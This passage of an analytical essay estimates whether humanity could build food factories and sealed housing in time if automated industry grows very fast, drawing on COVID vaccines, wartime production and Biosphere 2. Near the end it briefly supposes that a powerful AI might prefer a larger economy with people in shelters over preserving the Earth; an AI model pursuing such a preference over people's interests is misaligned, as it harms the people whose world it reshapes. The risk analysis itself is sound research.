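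Agreeing on a plan before the danger appears is a more promising way to save time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) recommends emergency plans for several kinds of extreme AI progress. A plan for environmental damage could settle who pays, what land is available for building and what measurement triggers the work. The Dutch had parts of such a plan ready before the 1953 flood.

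A slow response can still arrive in time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the time between important changes in deployed AI, τ_AI, with the time needed to assess and respond to them, τ_response. Even when τ_AI is shorter, existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or developers may wait until safeguards are ready. Protection designed to handle the forecast level of damage could likewise make up for a slow response.

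### Design

AI has sped up design more than the testing that follows it. In January 2025, Microsoft researchers described an AI model that proposes new materials with chosen properties. A laboratory made one of the proposed materials, and its stiffness came within 20% of the target. Before a new material could be used in shelters, engineers would have to learn how years of sun and rain affect it, and manufacturers would have to learn to make it by the tonne.

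Crops are slower because plants need time to grow. Breeders can use AI to choose which plants to cross, but if a new maize variety takes six generations and breeders can grow three a year, it will still take two years before the first field trial.

Robots might eventually do much of the building and testing, but so far they mostly repeat narrow tasks. In 2025, humanoid robots at a BMW factory in South Carolina loaded metal parts into fixtures during the production of more than 30,000 cars. That task is much easier than building a greenhouse on a muddy slope.

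### COVID-19 vaccines

COVID-19 vaccines are probably the best example of fast protection against a new danger. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and American government researchers settled on a vaccine design two days later. They did this without today's AI, which could have saved little time on that step.

The first authorised COVID-19 vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, took 326 days from genetic sequence to authorisation, according to *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022) by CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development. Trials in people took about two-thirds of that time. By the time they ended, the world had recorded 1.6 million deaths from the disease.

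The table adds trial and dose dates from the Center for Health Security's *COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timeline* (2021) and coverage figures from Devex and Gavi (2023). Gavi is an alliance that helps poorer countries get vaccines. The last column shows how much a harm that doubles every year would have grown over the same time.

| Milestone | Days after the sequence | Harm that doubles every year |
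|---|---|---|
| First trial in people starts | 103 | 1.2 times as large |
| Final trial starts | 198 | 1.5 times |
| First authorisation | 326 | 1.9 times |
| 100 million doses given | 386 | 2.1 times |
| 1 billion doses given | 469 | 2.4 times |
| 8% of people in low-income countries have had a dose | 710 | 3.8 times |
| 57% of people in lower-income economies have had two doses | About 1,440 | 15 times |

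Rich countries produced and delivered vaccines very quickly once regulators had approved them. The number of doses given worldwide rose tenfold in 83 days, doubling about every 25 days. Poor countries waited much longer. In December 2021, 76% of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with 8.1% in low-income countries. Devex attributes the gap partly to rich countries hoarding doses and restricting exports. By August 2024, only 39% of people in Africa had received a dose, according to the anti-poverty group ONE. Supply was the main obstacle there until early 2022, but coverage stayed low after supply improved, probably in part because fewer people still saw a need for vaccination.

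CEPI wants to get a vaccine authorised within 100 days of recognising the next pandemic virus. It allows about five weeks to adapt a prototype vaccine, eight weeks to test it and one week to approve it. Researchers would do much of the work before the outbreak, by developing prototypes for many virus families, setting up trial networks and keeping factories ready. Regulators would also have to approve the vaccine for the people at highest risk before anyone knew how well it prevented disease. Without these changes, CEPI thinks that existing methods could shorten the process from 326 days to only about 250 to 300.

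AI could shorten the five weeks, but that would leave nine. The vaccine also had advantages over a shelter. A dose is tiny, costs a few dollars and can protect other people by slowing the spread of the disease, whereas a sealed house is large and protects only the people inside it.

### Wartime factories

The United States converted much of its industry to war production in the early 1940s. Military spending rose from under 2% of national output in 1940 to about 40% by 1944. American factories made about 13,000 aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, so production doubled roughly every 1.4 years. The first Liberty cargo ships took about eight months to build, but by 1943 the average was about six weeks.

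Even this effort took years. Ford started building its Willow Run bomber factory in 1941 and only got close to its target of one bomber an hour in 1944. Aircraft production rose a little over sevenfold between 1940 and 1944, while a harm that doubled every year would have grown 16-fold.

When the United States mobilized for the Second World War, manufacturers already knew how to make engines and steel plate, and millions of unemployed people were available to work. An automated economy would use robots instead of these workers and could probably convert faster. But the attack on Pearl Harbor ended most of the political argument within a day, and gradual environmental damage might never produce a similar shock.

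### Food without farms

If industry took over the world's farmland, people would need another source of food before their stores ran out. García Martínez, Behr and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* that the world stores enough food for about six months. Most of them work with ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to feed everyone after catastrophes such as a nuclear winter.

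The fastest measure is to stop using crops for animal feed and biofuel. Animal feed takes 36% of the calories in the world's crops, and biofuels and other uses take another 9%. García Martínez and colleagues estimate that eating all of these crops directly would give people about 70% more calories, enough to feed roughly four billion more people. In the worst nuclear winter the researchers consider, redirecting these crops, rationing food and wasting less would raise the food available from 15% to 51% of what people need.

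Factories and seaweed farms could supply some of the rest. Wood is mostly chains of sugar molecules, which people can't digest. Paper mills already turn wood into pulp, and with some new equipment they could use enzymes to break the pulp down into edible sugar. Other factories could grow protein-rich bacteria on natural gas.

| Food source | Time to ramp up | Possible contribution |
|---|---|---|
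| Crops now used for feed and fuel | Almost immediate | About 70% more crop calories |
| Sugar from converted paper mills | Production starts after 5 months | About 28% of food needs within the first year |
| Protein from bacteria fed on natural gas | 12 months | 7–11% of protein needs |
| Seaweed | 9–14 months | Equivalent to 45% of food demand |

The seaweed estimate comes from a 2024 study by Florian Jehn and colleagues. It counts seaweed used for animal feed and biofuel as well as food, because seaweed's high iodine content limits how much people can safely eat. The contributions can't simply be added together, since the projects would compete for the same steel and builders, and sugar provides energy but no protein.

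ALLFED estimates that a large food factory usually takes around two years to build, or seven to eight months with fast methods such as building around the clock. Even seven months is longer than stored food would last if harvests stopped suddenly. ALLFED suggests building some factories now, which would cost money upfront but save time later.

These plans suit a gradual loss of farmland better than a nuclear winter. If people ate all the crops now used for feed and fuel, and shared them evenly, they could lose about 41% of cropland without having less food than now. If solar panels were replacing the cropland and their area doubled every year, they would cover the last field about 15 months after passing that point. Six months of stored food would run out two or three weeks before then. If people started building food factories when panels covered only a tenth of cropland, they would have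 more than three years before the last field was covered.

Cost doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle for the world as a whole. In *David Denkenberger on using paper mills and seaweed to feed everyone*, ALLFED's co-founder estimates that feeding someone entirely on sugar from wood would cost about a dollar a day. For eight billion people, that comes to $2.9 trillion a year, or about 2.4% of world output. A dollar a day would still be too much for the poorest families, and nobody could live on sugar alone.

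Physical supply is a bigger problem. Existential Crunch's *Resilient foods* notes that industrial foods need working power grids and ports, so they fail if infrastructure collapses. Making sugar from wood also requires forests, which solar panels might replace along with the farms. Some bacteria can grow on hydrogen, which factories can make from water and electricity. García Martínez, Egbejimba and colleagues studied these bacteria as a food source for catastrophes that block the sun for years.

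An automated economy would have abundant electricity. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy. If the factories converted electricity into food energy at 10% efficiency, feeding eight billion people would take about 8 terawatts, or 40% of the world's present energy use. An economy with ten times as much energy would need only 4% of its supply.

### Sealed habitats

People can survive the loss of farmland if they have new sources of food, and they can survive most heat in cooled buildings that draw in outside air. Sealed homes that recycle air are necessary only if the air outside becomes toxic or unbreathable. Researchers have tried a few such sealed systems, mostly to prepare for living on the Moon or Mars.

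| Trial | Crew | Duration | What it recycled or grew | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS-3, Siberia, 1972–73 | 3 | 180 days | About 99% of air, 85% of water and half of food, in results from 1968 | Crew ate dried meat from outside |
| Biosphere 2, Arizona, 1991–93 | 8 | 2 years | About 80% of food | Oxygen fell from 21% to 14% |
| Lunar Palace 1, Beijing, 2017–18 | 4 at a time | 370 days | All oxygen and water, 73% of food by dry weight | Carbon dioxide rose after crew changes |

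Biosphere 2 had by far the most trouble. Its builders packed the soil with compost to boost harvests, and soil microbes used up oxygen as they broke the compost down. Much of the carbon dioxide this produced reacted with the building's bare concrete instead of building up in the air, which hid the problem. After 16 months, the crew's doctor could no longer do simple arithmetic, and managers pumped in oxygen from outside. Rosen (2015), in *Benchmarks*, also describes poor harvests, an ant infestation and a crew that split into two factions, which eventually stopped speaking to each other.

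If the air outside had been poisonous, the managers would have needed stored oxygen or a way to make it, and a crew member who left for medical treatment would have had nowhere safe to go.

Lunar Palace 1 went much better. Two teams of four volunteers took turns inside, and one team stayed for 200 days. At first, the incoming team breathed out more carbon dioxide than the plants could absorb. This slowed the plants' growth, which made the problem worse until operators adjusted the lights and the waste treatment. Engineers also cut the power for up to four hours at a time, and the air returned to normal within a day.

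These three runs total only about 22 person-years of experience. AI could monitor the air and adjust a habitat faster than people can, but designers would still need long trials because some faults take months to appear. Industry that doubled every year would quadruple during a two-year trial.

Energy is another difficulty. BIOS-3 used 400 kilowatts of electricity for three people, according to the Institute of Biophysics' *BIOS-3*. At that rate, eight billion people would need about 1,070 terawatts, over 50 times the world's present energy use and slightly more than Freitas thought machines could safely release as heat. Biosphere 2's generators supplied an average of 700 kilowatts for eight people, in addition to sunlight, according to *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon*. Modern LED lamps would need much less power than BIOS-3's xenon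 lamps. But if people needed protection from waste heat, billions of sealed homes could make the problem noticeably worse.

### Sealed housing for eight billion people

Suppose people notice the damage when industry is ten times its present size, and the damage crosses a habitability threshold when industry is 100 times its present size. Industry would double 3.3 times between those two points. Suppose also that sealed housing costs $200,000 per person. Housing eight billion people would then cost $1.6 quadrillion, about 13 years of today's world output. If output grew in step with industry, the same housing would cost 1.3 years of output by the time people noticed the damage.

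Output would keep growing while people argued and built. Let *D* be the doubling time in years and *a* the number of years people take to agree. If each home takes six months to build, the share of output, *s*, that they must spend on housing from then on is:

*s* = 0.9 / (*D* × (10 × 2^(−0.5/*D*) − 2^(*a*/*D*)))

The first term in the inner brackets is the output at the last moment builders can start a home and still finish it in time. The second is the output when people agree. Both are multiples of the output when people noticed the damage.

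| Doubling time | Agree at once | Agree after 1 year | Agree after 2 years | Agree after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 0.4% of output | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 2 years | 6% | 6% | 7% | 16% |
| 1 year | 15% | 18% | 29% | Impossible |
| 6 months | 45% | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| 3 months | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

Whether protection can be built in time depends mostly on how quickly industry doubles. If doubling takes 23 years, people can argue for five years with little harm. If it takes three months, they can't finish the protection in time even if they agree immediately and devote everything they produce to it.

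If industry doubles every year, whether protection is built in time depends on how long people take to agree, and extra spending can make up for only a little of the delay. People who spend 20% of output can take up to 16 months to agree and still build protection in time. At 40%, roughly the share of output the United States spent on the Second World War, they can take 27 months. Spending all of their output would add only four or five months. Noticing the damage when industry is five times its present size, rather than ten, would give them an extra year.

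Construction time also matters, because an economy that doubles every year builds most of the homes near the end. If people agreed at once and spent 15% of output, but each home took a year to build instead of six months, about 2.7 billion people would still lack one when the damage crossed the threshold.

The assumed price is very optimistic. Biosphere 2 cost $150 million to $200 million for eight people, roughly $19 million to $25 million each, so mass production and robot labour would have to make sealed housing about 100 times cheaper to reach it. At $2 million per person, people couldn't finish in time with yearly doubling even if they agreed at once and spent everything. But if the danger were heat and a cooled room cost $10,000 per person, they would need to spend less than 1% of output.

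The example also assumes that people own the new industry, or can tax it, and that spending on housing doesn't slow its growth. If every owner spent 40% of output on housing and growth slowed in proportion, industry would double every 1.7 years instead of every year. People would have about 5.5 years before the threshold instead of 3.3. But owners who refused to pay could keep expanding their industry at the old rate.

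### Protecting people or stopping the damage

Owners could also stop expanding when industry reached ten times its present size. Damage that depends on the size of industry at a given time, such as lost farmland, would then never reach the threshold. If people still wanted sealed homes, they could build them for everyone in six and a half years using 20% of output. Carbon dioxide would keep building up even if industry stopped growing, so owners would have to cut emissions too.

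Ordinary people would probably lose little by stopping there. Output would average about $150,000 per person, and many would prefer that to living in a sealed house in a larger economy. For a powerful AI, the larger economy could be the better option, since Greenblatt expects shelters to use less of its resources than preserving the Earth would.

An important advantage of shelters over a limit on industry is that a partly finished programme still saves people. Homes for 80% of humanity would protect 6.4 billion people, and a single country could start building without waiting for the rest. A limit on industry fails if enough owners ignore it. If owners of 80% of industry stopped expanding at ten times its present size while the other 20% kept doubling every year, total industry would still reach 100 times its present size, but 5.5 years later instead of 3.3.

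That delay would make shelters much more feasible. Without any limit, people would have to agree on housing immediately to finish it using 15% of output. With the partial limit, they could take three years to agree and still finish using about the same share.
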